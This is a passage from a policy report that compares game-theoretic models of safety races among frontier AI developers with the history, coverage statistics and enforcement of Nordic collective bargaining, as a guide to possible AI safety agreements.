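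If the danger is low, the companies always race. If it is high, racing cannot last, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, both racing and restraint are possible, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A pledge without penalties could help here, because it might change those expectations. Cooperation is harder if a company can hide its progress, since it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The companies may therefore have to agree to disclose their internal models before they can agree to slow down.

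Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about pledges. In the model, three developers divide their computing power among customers, safety and research on more capable models. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed through an 18-month period of rapid progress.

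A common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff would extend the 18 months to 69 and reduce the risk to 6 percent. If one developer adopted the same pace alone, the others would slow down only partly. The risk would then fall to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. All three could promise to slow down together, but each would then gain by speeding up again.

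Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Part of the benefit would disappear because the developers would race faster.

These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. But the rule leaves less than a thousandth of computing power for research on more capable models. A milder rule that allowed at most a year's delay would still leave the risk at 47 percent in the main scenario. A common rule need not be a statute, since an enforceable agreement that bound every developer would have the same effect in the model. However, competitors who agree to limit their research may violate antitrust law, so they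 might need a government's permission.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which used language models as players, describes a race game in which a careful move advances a company by 1 step and a careless one by 1.5, but each careless move raises the chance of losing everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players made more careless moves when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's last move. The players were not running AI companies, but the result suggests that developers that are falling behind would find an agreement hardest to keep.

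### Adding sanctions to a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can agree in advance to accept penalties. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. Each round, a developer can pay 1 to be careful, or skip the payment and move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In a simulated population of 100, developers gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

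If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, two developers are jointly better off being careful once the chance of disaster exceeds about 33 percent. But carefulness spreads by itself only when that chance exceeds about 78 percent. Between those thresholds, developers would benefit from being careful but don't choose to be.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers commit to being careful before the race starts. The commitment counts only if both accept it, and a developer that breaks it is slowed down, either by an outside institution or by the other developer, which loses some of its own speed by imposing the penalty. In part of the middle range, the most successful players commit, keep their word and punish those who break theirs. They also race against anyone who refuses to commit, so refusing brings no advantage over them. When the danger is greater, players tend to be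 careful without any commitment.

Penalising all carelessness worked less well. Punishment that was severe and easy to impose also discouraged risk-taking that benefited the developers, while less efficient punishment allowed much of the harmful carelessness to continue. Letting developers choose whether to commit reduced both problems.

The "voluntary commitments" in the title are enforceable agreements, so the result doesn't support relying on promises that nobody can enforce. The model also leaves out the public. In it, a disaster costs the careless developer its earnings and harms nobody else, which is why a 30 percent chance of one can count as worth taking. If the disaster were an epidemic, carelessness would be desirable over a much smaller range.

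### When a weak rule reduces safety

A weak safety standard can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Each can invest in safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product.

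With the costs and revenue in Laufer and colleagues' example, if the two companies share the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without regulation, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A legal minimum of 0.38 that applies only to the specialist lowers the product's safety to 0.38, even though the unregulated product already exceeds that minimum. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.38 even without help, so it invests nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

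Stronger requirements on both companies can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would like to promise this extra work, but the specialist moves last and would do less once the developer had invested. Regulation makes the promise credible, and an enforceable contract between the two companies might too, at least while customers are willing to pay for the extra safety.

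A negotiated agreement could have the same perverse effect. A union or a hospital's patients may find it easier to bargain with the organisation that uses an AI system than with the distant company that developed it. If they win only a modest safety standard from that organisation, the developer may leave more of the safety work to its customer.

### Secret breaches and people outside the bargain

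Most of these models assume that everyone can see who is cooperating. In the six-developer example, a developer could sign and then secretly skip the work, saving 10 and losing only its own benefit of 3, for a net gain of 7. A sanction of 8 deters this if the others are certain to find out. If the chance of detection is one in four, the sanction has to exceed 28. The chance of discovering that a developer ran a required test badly could be far lower, and it can't be derived from a model.

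Even perfect enforcement would not make developers take harm to other people into account. Suppose a further precaution costs a developer 20, benefits each of the six developers by 3 and spares the public harm worth 100. The developers together gain only 18, so they would not include it in an agreement among themselves. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a regulator negotiates for the public and could demand the precaution, but how much of it the regulator gets still depends on how likely a legislature is to act.

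## How Nordic labour standards are bargained and enforced

In formal models, a company bargains to avoid a sanction or a statute. Danish employers made their first general agreement with the unions after a lockout that hurt both sides. Swedish employers made their most famous agreement largely to keep the legislature from intervening.

### The founding compromises

In the 1890s, Danish workers often struck at one company until it was under heavy pressure, then spread the strike to another nearby. Employers responded by locking out all the industry's workers in the area. In 1898 each side formed a national confederation. The unions' founding congress had 405 delegates representing 70,000 workers, according to Grelle's *DsF and the September Settlement*, and their confederation managed a common strike fund.

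The decisive dispute began among carpenters in Jutland in April 1899, and by late May employers had locked out workers in 11 trades. According to *September compromise marks 100th anniversary* (1999), an article from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, the employers meant the lockout as a preventive war but apparently overestimated their own strength. The unions held out for more than three months, with help from abroad and food from farmers.

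The September Compromise ended the lockout. Employers won recognition of their right to direct the work and an end to surprise strikes. A stoppage needed a three-quarters vote and two warnings, the first at least two weeks before it began. Unions won the right to organise, and each confederation accepted that the other could call stoppages. A company could not escape these terms by resigning from its confederation while the agreement was in force.

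The main principles still applied a century later. *Labour Lore and Labour Law* (Arthurs, 1963) describes the compromise as virtually the only substantive "law" of Danish labour relations for over sixty years. The parties imposed it on themselves and entrusted its enforcement to an essentially private labour court with statutory authority.

Swedish employers made a similar trade in 1905, after a lockout in the engineering industry. They accepted fixed minimum wages and the right to join a union, and the unions accepted that employers could hire whomever they wanted. Employers then used a secret recruitment bureau to find workers who did not belong to socialist unions. This failed because the workers they most wanted were members. Kjellberg (2017), in *Self-regulation versus State Regulation in Swedish Industrial Relations*, concludes that the agreement alone did not secure union rights, which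 depended on the unions' ability to defend them.

Legislators had little part in this until 1928, when Sweden passed laws on collective agreements and a labour court. The laws created the peace obligation, a duty not to strike or lock out workers over matters settled by an agreement while it is in force. Employers gained protection from strikes during a contract. They also made sure sympathy action stayed legal, because they used sympathy lockouts themselves. Unions lost some of their freedom to strike and held a one-day protest strike, but they gained a court where they could enforce agreements against employers.

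In 1932 the court ruled that employers could dismiss workers without giving a reason, even where the collective agreement did not mention dismissal. A court or arbitrator interpreting an AI safety agreement would also have to decide matters the agreement does not mention, and might decide them in the developer's favour.

Private employers in manufacturing, commerce and banking had refused to negotiate with white-collar unions, which could not force them to. A 1936 law required these employers to negotiate, but not to compromise or sign anything.

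By then a government commission had proposed that unions and employers write their own rules for industrial peace, with the state intervening only if they failed. Employers feared laws on dismissals and against sympathy lockouts. According to nordics.info's *Sweden's Saltsjöbaden Agreement*, the two confederations signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden in December 1938 after nearly two years of talks. The agreement set up a joint labour market board and a grievance procedure, and limited industrial action.

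Workers also gained at least a week's notice of layoffs and, if their union asked for it, consultation. Employers still did not have to justify a dismissal, and they kept the sympathy lockout. In terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, employers avoided a possible law by granting part of what it might have required. Workers did not get a statute on employment protection until 1974.

### From a national wage to a court judgment

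Sweden has no statutory minimum wage, and no public authority monitors whether employers keep their collective agreements. According to Fransson and Kjellberg's *Collective bargaining and minimum wage regime in Sweden (2026)*, about 300 of the country's 620 sectoral agreements set specific minimum wages. Unions are almost entirely responsible for checking that employers pay these minimums.

Negotiations over the lowest hourly wage for a building worker, for example, start in a different industry. Since 1997, unions and employers in manufacturing have bargained first, because Sweden depends on manufacturing exports, and their pay rise has served as the norm for the whole economy. This arrangement also began under pressure from the government, which had signalled that it would intervene if the parties could not slow wage growth to the level of Sweden's main competitors.

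Other unions then coordinate their demands around the norm. They negotiate raises for the lowest paid as a fixed sum instead of a percentage, so that the gap between low and high wages does not widen (Härmä, 2026, *Minimum wage in Sweden*). Each industry sets its own lower rates for beginners. In construction these rise with each year of trade school, while hotels and restaurants have four rates for unskilled workers under 20.

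Agreements usually last about three years, but some are shorter. Visita and HRF's *Kollektivavtal* (2025), between the hotel and restaurant employers and their workers' union, runs from April 2025 to March 2027 and regulates overtime, rosters and trial employment. When an agreement expires, the peace obligation ends, and the union can strike after giving seven working days' notice. The old terms still apply while the parties negotiate. An AI agreement with an expiry date would similarly give both sides a regular chance to replace a test that no longer worked.

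The construction agreement binds companies that belong to the employers' association. Other companies can sign a substitute agreement, a contract with the union that applies the industry's terms. Employers and local union branches then adapt the national terms to each workplace, which can cause disputes. In Arbetsdomstolen's *Dom nr 16/19* (2019), a Swedish Labour Court judgment, two companies had signed both substitute agreements and separate wage agreements. The parties disagreed about whether the wage agreements fixed hourly pay for all workers or only for skilled ones.

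The construction agreement requires employers to issue itemised pay slips and to keep supplying the union with data for its reviews, so that the union can check whether they pay the agreed wage. The Swedish labour lawyer Ann Numhauser-Henning, whose work Kjellberg discusses, argues that agreements allow a degree of control at each workplace "that the legislator can only dream of". But this control depends on having union representatives at the workplace, and Fransson and Kjellberg report that the share of members who have one has been falling for many years in almost all unions.

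If the union finds a breach, it can take the employer to the Labour Court, which includes members from both the union and employer sides. In Arbetsdomstolen's *Dom nr 78/18* (2018), a Latvian company had accepted the construction agreement and then paid its workers too little. The court considered the company's gain from the low wages when it set the damages.

Damages set in this way depend less on the claimant's own loss than ordinary contract damages do. Arbetsdomstolen's *Dom nr 11/24* (2024) concerns another Latvian company, where the building workers' union had no members but sued anyway. The court found that the company had broken the rules on overtime and public-holiday pay. An AI agreement could apply the same principle, so that a developer that skipped a test would owe damages based on what it gained by releasing the model early, even if the counterparty lost nothing.

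Unions also sue for wages owed to their members. In *AD 2026 nr 46* (2026), the Food Workers' Union claimed pay and damages from a company with a substitute agreement. Arbetsdomstolen gave a default judgment in June.

A worker outside the union has less protection. Arbetsdomstolen's *Dom nr 31/14* (2014) concerns a pastry cook who was not a union member. The court found that because the employer had not applied the collective agreement at the workplace, the agreement's terms were not part of the cook's contract. An employer that ignored the agreement altogether could owe a non-member less than one that had generally followed it.

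These judgments show that the union can enforce the wage once it discovers a breach, but not how many breaches it misses. Fransson and Kjellberg report that employers in construction, forest planting and berry-picking sometimes pay temporary foreign workers less than the minimum.

### The laws behind the bargain

Swedish legislators leave wages to unions and employers, but they have passed many laws on how the two sides deal with each other. The constitution guarantees the right to take industrial action, and a strike does not have to be proportionate to the union's demand. A union can therefore threaten a company with much greater losses than the wage increase would cost.

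The Co-determination Act of 1976 requires employers to keep unions informed about how the business is developing and to negotiate with them before important changes. Once the negotiations are over, the employer can decide alone. *Co-determination*, a guide from the engineering employers' association Teknikföretagen, notes that the Act gives no specific rights to individual employees.

Unions can bargain away some of this information. In 2025, white-collar workers in the tech sector won shorter working hours but had to accept smaller pay rises and more limited information rights. A body that negotiated with an AI developer for several groups might make a similar trade, for example by giving up access to test results in return for money. If the public's safety depended on that access, a statute would have to stop the parties from bargaining it away.

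Another law entitles union representatives to do their union work during paid hours and protects them from retaliation. Without it, an employer could withhold pay for the time they spend monitoring, or punish them for doing it.

Swedish employers and unions can agree to replace parts of several statutes. When a company cuts jobs, the Employment Protection Act of 1974 sets an order of dismissal that favours workers with longer service, but the employer and the union can agree on a different one. If they can't agree, the statutory order applies. AI legislation could work the same way, with a standard test that a developer and a qualified counterparty could replace by agreement. Unlike the parties in Sinzheimer's scheme, Swedish unions and employers can replace the statutory order with almost any other, so the worker's protection depends more on the strength of the union.

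These statutes date mostly from the 1970s, when Swedish unions lost some faith in agreements. The unions understood a 1966 agreement on works councils to require companies to consult them before large layoffs and reorganisations, but many companies did not. The Metalworkers' Union turned towards legislation in 1969, and the main union confederation followed.

Accounts differ on who started the move to legislation. The researcher Svante Nycander argues that politicians initiated the law on employment protection, while Kjellberg credits the unions with the Co-determination Act. Either way, an agreement that employers often ignored helped bring about a statute. Unions and employers were then supposed to fill in the details of co-determination by agreement, but nothing compelled them to, and the main private-sector confederations did not reach an agreement until 1982.

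A law meant to support collective agreements can also fail. Since 2017, companies that win public contracts in Sweden must, "if necessary", offer pay and hours no worse than the minimum in the relevant collective agreement. The Swedish National Audit Office reported in 2025 that this rule had not taken effect in practice. Governments that hope to spread AI safety terms through their purchasing could have the same difficulty if nobody checks whether officials include those terms in contracts.

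The Swedish state intervenes less in collective bargaining than its neighbours do. Kjellberg (2023) notes in *The Nordic Model of Industrial Relations* that Danish governments have often turned a mediator's proposal into law and that Norwegian governments can stop a strike and impose arbitration. Finland also extends agreements to employers who never signed them, as does Norway in some industries. The Swedish National Mediation Office can postpone a strike by up to 14 days, but it rarely does, and the parties can reject its proposals.

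### Norway's technology agreements

Norwegian unions used collective bargaining to influence computer systems half a century ago. In the late 1960s, local branches of the Iron and Metal Workers' Union asked the national union for advice about computer-controlled machines, but it had little to offer. In 1970 the union's congress resolved to oppose systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor".

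The union turned to Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center who had helped create the programming language Simula. With his encouragement, it applied for public research money to build knowledge "at least equal to that which is available to the employers". *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes the resulting project as the first major one in Norway that a union had carried out without employers. The employers' association tried to move the project to a different institute, whose researchers it felt more comfortable with, but the union refused.

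The project began in January 1971 with branches at four companies. At first, the researchers studied planning and control systems and wrote reports on them. Elgsaas and Hegna (2009), in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*, recount that Nygaard soon worried that shop stewards would not read the reports. That autumn the project changed its definition of a result, so that a report counted only if it led the union or its members to act.

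The researchers wrote a textbook for shop stewards, and the four branches then investigated their own workplaces with help from outside experts. The branch at Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer, evaluated a new control system, and the branch at a bicycle factory examined the plans for a new building. By the time the project ended in 1973, about 120 people had helped produce its eight reports.

In 1974 the tyre manufacturer Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control production, and its local union asked Nygaard for help in the negotiations. Elgsaas and Hegna call the outcome the world's first data agreement. It gave employees the right to be informed about computer systems and to take part in designing, introducing and using them. Less than a year later, the national confederations of unions and employers signed a framework agreement on the same subject, and the government made a similar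 one with public-sector unions.

The agreements assumed that a shop steward would have the chance to learn enough to judge how a system would affect working conditions. Employees could elect additional stewards specifically for this purpose, who became known as data shop stewards. Workers had found that the employers' computer experts often could not communicate with them or understand their problems, so a right to information would have achieved little without someone on their side who could interpret it.

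The Work Environment Act of 1977 then put the main principle into law. Section 12 required employers to inform workers and their representatives about planning and control systems, train them and involve them in the design. Unlike the agreement, it applied to every enterprise in Norway and to systems that did not use a computer. The wider coverage mattered because 46 percent of the Norwegian labour force belonged to no union that year, according to figures in *Bargaining and Participation in Norway*.

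The statute reinforced the agreements and did not replace them. The *Basic Agreement LO–NHO 2018–2021* (2018), between the same private-sector parties, still has a supplementary agreement on technological development and computerised systems. NITO and NHO's *The main agreement NITO* (2026), which covers engineers and technologists until 2029, has one chapter on technology in the enterprise and another on control and monitoring.

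The evidence about results is favourable but thin. Elgsaas and Hegna conclude that Norwegian employers introduced computers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly without conflict, largely because of the unions' involvement and section 12. Elgsaas had sat on the project's steering committee. The two also do not compare Norway with a country that lacked such agreements, so Norway's generally cooperative labour relations might explain part of the lack of conflict. According to the news report *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*, Nygaard told a seminar in New Zealand that technology agreements covered 90 percent of Norwegian workplaces. However, a workplace could have an agreement without using it much.

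These agreements are the closest Nordic precedent for bargaining over AI, because they gave workers some influence over the systems they had to use before those systems were finished. They suit the use of AI at work better than the release of a frontier model, because the developer that would have to test the model is usually not the workers' employer.

### Bargaining without a strong union

Sweden also has examples of standards without effective enforcement. In 1916 the Journalists' Union and the newspaper publishers agreed on a "normal contract" with minimum wages, but it was only a recommendation, and few newspapers took much notice of it. By 1935, fewer than 40 percent of the union's members were earning the minimum, and the journalists did not get a binding collective agreement until 1954. The publishers had negotiated the terms with the union, so negotiation alone was not enough to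 make newspapers comply. Office employees did worse, as the employers' confederation refused to accept the normal contract their association drew up in 1929.

Danish legislators protected white-collar workers more directly, with a 1938 law that set notice periods and sickness benefits. They passed it partly because the Conservatives hoped it would make union membership less attractive. The commercial and office workers' union could get a collective agreement only at companies where it had enough members, and the threshold is now half the employees in its field. Many of its members have no agreement, so the statute remains important to them.

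Even in the strongest Nordic industries, bargaining depends on both employers and workers being organised. Employers' associations bind thousands of companies at a time, and unions have the money and members to strike. Dølvik (2022), in *Strengthening the Nordic working life model*, a background paper for the Nordic labour ministers, warns that agreements in several industries are nearing the point where they can no longer regulate wage competition. He argues that the state must support these organisations more, for instance through tax incentives for employers and workers who sign agreements.

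Danish unions never showed much interest in a legal procedure for forcing employers to recognise them. According to Arthurs, they reasoned that a union too weak to win recognition would also be too weak to negotiate a good agreement. If a legislature created a body to bargain with AI developers for the public, that body would have no labour to withhold, so without a sanction of its own it would be in much the same position as the journalists in 1916.

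## Statistics on coverage and gaps in Nordic agreements

A collective agreement can replace a minimum wage law only for the workers it covers. Swedish agreements cover 88 percent of employees, but Norwegian ones cover only about half of those in the private sector. Both figures depend on how statisticians count, and the Swedish figure excludes some of the workers employers are most likely to underpay.

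### How statisticians count covered workers

The Swedish National Mediation Office, a government agency, gets its figures from employers. Since 2022, Sweden's annual wage statistics have recorded whether a collective agreement applies. Ljunglöf (2025) explains in *Kollektivavtalstäckning och arbetsmarknadens organisationer 2024* that the statistics include every public employer and a sample covering about half of all private employees. They exclude people who work less than 5 percent of full time, people who earn under 12,000 kronor a month, and people in job-creation and similar programmes.

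Estimates of collective agreement coverage in Norway differ between company records and surveys of workers. Nergaard (2025), in *Organisasjonsgrader, tariffavtaledekning og arbeidskonflikter 2023 og 2024*, counts employees whose workplace belongs to a pension scheme open only to companies with a collective agreement. This should overstate coverage, because it includes people whose own jobs fall outside the agreement. Yet the records put private-sector coverage at about 47 percent, while 55 percent of private-sector workers in a 2019 survey said that an agreement set their pay at least in part. Nergaard attributes the difference to workers who wrongly believe an agreement covers them. The records also miss some agreements, so the true figure is uncertain.

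For Denmark, *Navigating the EU Directive on Adequate Minimum Wages* (Hemme, 2025) cites estimates from the employers' confederation. *Collective Bargaining in Europe* (Kosonen, Lombardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for the whole Finnish labour market. The private-sector figures for Finland and Iceland are older and come from Dølvik's paper for the Nordic labour ministers, as reported in Nordic Labour Journal's *The labour ministers consider collective agreements’ position in the Nordics*. The table also gives union density, the share of employees who belong to a trade union.

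| Country | Coverage, all employees | Coverage, private sector | Union density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (2025) | 88% | 83% | 69% |
| Denmark (latest estimates) | 81% | 72% | 68% |
| Norway (2023) | 65% | 48% | 51% |
| Finland (various years) | almost 90% | 65% | 51% |
| Iceland (various years) | no comparable figure | 90% | 92% |

Agreements cover all public-sector employees in Sweden and Norway and nearly all in Denmark, so the gaps are almost entirely in private companies.

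The coverage figures for Norway and Finland depend on whether they include workers covered only by extension, a legal act that makes an agreement binding on employers who did not sign it. Norwegian statisticians normally leave these workers out because extension applies only to parts of the agreement, mainly minimum pay. Including them raises Nergaard's figure for private-sector coverage from 48 to 59 percent and for total coverage from 65 to 72 percent. Finland's total already includes them, but its private-sector figure of 65 percent apparently does not.

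Coverage also doesn't measure how demanding an agreement is. In the main part of Denmark's private sector, one in four full-time employees has an agreement that contains no wage figure, only rules for negotiating pay at each company. In Italy, where coverage is almost complete, Kosonen and colleagues report that a minority of companies take advantage of unclear rules to choose which agreement they apply. An AI developer could similarly sign with the least demanding counterparty it can find and still count as covered.

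### Sweden in 2024

About 4 million Swedish employees had a collective agreement in 2024 and 560,000 did not. All of the 560,000 worked in the private sector, where coverage was 82 percent. Around 290,000 of them worked in companies with fewer than ten employees, and only about 17,500 in companies with 500 or more, although companies of that size employed around a million people.

| Employees in the company | Sweden, 2024 | Norway, 2023 |
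|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 44% | 7% (1–4 employees), 19% (5–9) |
| 10–19 | 70% | 30% |
| 500 or more | 98% | 86% |

Coverage also varied by occupation. In the private sector, agreements covered 89 percent of blue-collar workers and 75 percent of white-collar workers. In the smallest companies, the figures were 57 and 28 percent.

Information and communication had the lowest coverage of any industry, at 55 percent, compared with 95 percent in manufacturing and 87 percent in construction. Coverage was 59 percent in a group of professional services that includes law, economics and engineering. More than half of all white-collar workers without an agreement worked in these two industries. Ljunglöf notes that the companies there without agreements are largely small.

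Fransson and Kjellberg point out that these statistics count only employees registered as living in Sweden. They omit seasonal labour migrants and posted workers, whom a foreign company sends to Sweden for a limited time. Including them might barely change the total: if there were 100,000 such workers and none had an agreement, coverage would fall from 88 to about 86 percent. A national average can therefore be high even if a standard fails completely for a small group.

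Some employers without an agreement seem to pay the rates set in agreements anyway. Fransson and Kjellberg say this happens quite often, so the 560,000 workers without an agreement are not all badly paid. Many are consultants or programmers who can negotiate for themselves.

### Falling membership and stable coverage

The share of Swedish workers in unions fell from 77 percent in 2006 to 69 percent in 2024, which fits the common description of the Nordic model as in decline. Among blue-collar workers it fell from 77 to 58 percent, and among white-collar workers from 77 to 74. But collective agreements have covered between 88 and 90 percent of all workers since 2005, and between 80 and 85 percent of those in the private sector.

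Much of the lost membership followed a change in government policy. Swedish workers have traditionally joined both a union and the state-subsidised unemployment insurance fund linked to it. In January 2007 a centre-right government sharply raised the funds' fees and abolished the tax reductions for fund and union fees. *Den svenska modellen 2026* (Kjellberg, 2026) reports that the unions lost 245,000 members in two years and that density fell by six percentage points. Funds whose members had higher unemployment also charged higher fees, so blue-collar workers usually paid more.

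Blue-collar density did not recover after the higher fees ended in 2013, while private-sector white-collar density recovered from 63 percent in 2008 to a record 70 percent in 2025. Kjellberg attributes the difference partly to temporary and part-time jobs being more common in blue-collar work. In 2006 density was 77 percent among both Swedish-born and foreign-born blue-collar workers. By 2025 it had fallen to 63 percent among the Swedish-born and 51 percent among the foreign-born, whose share of blue-collar workers had grown to more than a third.

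The years 2007 and 2008 provide a useful test of whether coverage depends on membership. Unions suddenly lost many members for reasons unrelated to their agreements, but coverage did not fall with membership. However, researchers adjusted how they calculated coverage in both years, which could hide a small change.

Coverage held up because employers stayed organised. A company bound by its association's agreement must apply its terms to both union members and non-members. In 2021, 71 percent of employees in privately owned companies were covered because their employer belonged to an association. Another 6 percent worked for employers with substitute agreements.

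The gap between union membership and agreement coverage is widest in hotels and restaurants, where only 28 percent of employees belonged to a union in 2025 but agreements covered 84 percent (Ljunglöf 2026, *Kollektivavtalstäckning och arbetsmarknadens organisationer 2025*). At least 56 percent of the industry's employees were therefore covered without being members. In the whole economy, about 1.6 million employees were not union members in 2024. Even if everyone without an agreement was among them, about a million non-members had their terms negotiated by unions they paid nothing to.

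Iceland counters this kind of free-riding by making all employees pay union fees, even if they are not members, according to a presentation by Kjellberg (2026). A body that bargained with AI developers for the public would find it even harder to collect contributions, because people would benefit from a safer model whether or not they paid. It would probably need tax money or a compulsory charge on developers.

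Union density is also a poor measure of bargaining strength in the other Nordic countries. Danish density fell after 2008 mainly because the workforce grew, while the number of union members stayed fairly stable until 2017 and then increased, according to FAOS (2026), a labour market research centre in Copenhagen. But one Danish union member in five now belongs to a "yellow" union, which charges low fees and usually doesn't negotiate agreements, keep a strike fund or have workplace representatives. In Finland, density has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2010, but coverage is still almost 90 percent because the state extends most industry agreements.

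### Where coverage is low or has fallen

High membership in employers' associations does not guarantee high coverage by collective agreements. In Norway, the share of private-sector employees whose company belonged to an employers' association rose from about half in the mid-1980s to 78 percent in 2024. The share whose workplace had a collective agreement was 50 percent in 2000 and 48 percent in 2023. Norwegian associations accept companies that have no agreement, and in the largest confederation these companies employ roughly a quarter of all workers at member companies. An AI industry association could similarly recruit every leading developer without binding any of them to a safety standard.

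Coverage can fall when employers leave their associations, as it has in Germany. Membership is voluntary there, as it is in Sweden, and many companies have left or never joined. Kosonen and colleagues report that German coverage has fallen from around 80 percent in the early 1990s to around 40 percent. Swedish employers have not done this, perhaps partly because an agreement lets them replace statutory rules that would otherwise apply. Nordic Labour Journal gives this as the reason for Sweden's high coverage, but offers no evidence to separate it from other causes, such as unions' freedom to strike. If the journal is right, Swedish wage agreements cover as many workers as they do partly because of statutes on other subjects.

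Coverage in the Nordic countries has changed little in recent years. In Denmark it fell from 82 to 81 percent over a few years. In Sweden the clearest sign of weakness is that companies outside the employers' associations are signing fewer new substitute agreements. They signed an average of 4,130 a year between 2012 and 2021, but only 1,653 in 2024 and just over 2,000 in 2025. So far this has not reduced national coverage, because many more companies become bound by collective agreements when they join an association, as about 7,500 did in 2025.

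### Fewer people to check the pay slips

Employers can keep coverage high without strong unions, but Swedish unions monitor the agreements, and they have fewer elected representatives to do it than they had in the 1990s. Sweden had about 360,000 of these representatives in the mid-1990s, around 254,000 by the late 2010s and 278,000 in 2023. White-collar unions had the largest drop, from 207,000 to 144,000, even though their membership grew.

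A representative who works alongside the staff can notice that a colleague's overtime is missing or that a new subcontractor has arrived. A union official at the regional office usually learns of such things only if somebody calls. The share of the metalworkers' union's members with a union branch at their workplace has fallen from three-quarters in 2006 to two-thirds now. In Unionen, the largest private white-collar union, that share is slightly under half. Among construction workers, the share of members who hold an elected union post has fallen from 12 percent to just under 9 percent.

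Three employers' organisations complained in 2025 that they had nobody to negotiate with at a growing number of workplaces. Companies generally prefer a local representative who knows the business. Kjellberg warns that the whole model could eventually collapse if workplace relations fail. Some unions have reversed the trend in recent years.

The workers who most need a representative are often the least likely to have one. Cleaners, home carers and delivery workers often work alone. In 2025, 44 percent of foreign-born employees who had been in Sweden for less than ten years belonged to a union, compared with 63 percent of those who had been there longer. Some newcomers do not know what a collective agreement is, and some languages have no word for it.

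AI agreements could also have high coverage but weak monitoring. Every leading developer might sign an agreement on testing, which would make official coverage 100 percent. But if the counterparty had only three people qualified to read the test results, many breaches could go unnoticed.

### What is known about underpayment

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often Swedish employers pay less than their agreements require. Fransson and Kjellberg describe the underpayment of temporary foreign workers in industries such as construction and berry-picking, which they say is often connected with other crime at work, but they give no sample or rate. These workers are also often missing from the coverage statistics, so those statistics can't show how well agreements protect them.

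The best available comparison of negotiated and statutory minimum wages is a 2015 study by Garnero and colleagues, which Kosonen and colleagues summarise. It used data from more than 1,100 collective agreements in 17 European countries. Minimum wages set by industry agreements were higher relative to the typical wage than those set by statute, but more workers earned less than the minimum. Fewer workers were paid below the minimum where agreements covered more of the workforce.

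This is evidence of a trade-off, but it does not prove that employers break agreements more often than statutes. A worker may earn less than an industry's minimum because no agreement covers the job, which is not a breach. A higher minimum also starts out with more workers near or below it. The countries differ in many other ways too, including how well they enforce any kind of rule.

Underpayment is also much harder to measure under negotiated agreements than under a single statutory minimum. An industry can have dozens of wage floors that depend on occupation, training and experience, and researchers have to match each worker to the right one. Using detailed records, Kosonen and colleagues could do this fairly precisely in Finland, Norway and Portugal, but had to estimate the floors in France, Italy and Germany. A wrong match may make a properly paid worker appear underpaid, or an underpaid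 worker appear properly paid.

Compliance rates are also a poor measure of which system protects people better. Suppose a statute sets a minimum wage of 100 and every employer pays it, while an agreement sets 120 and one employer in ten pays only 100. The agreement has more breaches, but nobody under it earns less than under the statute. If those employers pay 60 instead, the statute may well be preferable. The same applies to AI safety, where the worst breach can matter far more than the average one.

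Norway covers some of the workers whom agreements miss by extending agreed minimum rates to every employer in an industry. These extended rates now apply in several industries with many labour migrants, including construction, cleaning and hotels. Nergaard estimates that in 2023 they applied to about 239,000 people whose workplace had no agreement. They applied to about half of all employees who worked in Norway without living there. These figures count workers who have a right to the minimum, whether or not they receive it.

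### A few large companies and many small ones

AI has a few very large developers and many small companies that build on their models. Suppose such an industry has five companies with 1,000 employees each and 200 companies with five employees each. At the Swedish rates, nearly all the large companies' workers and 44 percent of the small companies' workers would have an agreement. About 90 percent of all workers would then be covered, but 112 of the 205 companies would have no agreement. At the Norwegian rates, about 75 percent of workers would be covered, and about 160 of the small companies would have no agreement.

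In Sweden in 2021, agreements covered about 77 percent of employees in privately owned companies, but only about 30 percent of the companies with employees. Which figure matters depends on who gets hurt when a company has no agreement. A restaurant with four employees can underpay four people, but a small AI company that removes the safeguards from a powerful model could endanger many more.

The figures by company size are more encouraging for agreements with the leading AI developers. Collective agreements cover nearly every large Swedish company, and a counterparty with limited staff can achieve a lot by focusing on a few large companies. If only the leading developers can train a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, an agreement that binds all of them would cover most of what matters. It would cover less as smaller companies gained the same ability.

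The low coverage in information and communication, 55 percent in Sweden and 32 percent in Norway, mostly reflects small companies and well-paid staff who see little need for a union to negotiate their wages. It is weak evidence about whether the same companies would accept an AI safety agreement, which would mainly protect people outside the company. But it does suggest that unions would start from a weak position if they tried to negotiate one, because many employers in the industry have never signed any collective agreement.

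## Employers who refuse to sign

Swedish law does not require any company to sign a collective agreement, but thousands sign one every year. According to Fransson and Kjellberg, 8,000 to 10,000 companies a year get an agreement by joining an employers' association, and another 2,000 to 4,000 sign substitute agreements directly with a union. Only two to ten new agreements a year, at most about one in a thousand, follow industrial action. In 2025, apart from a long dispute at Tesla, unions went on strike to demand an agreement only twice, both times briefly and in the food industry.

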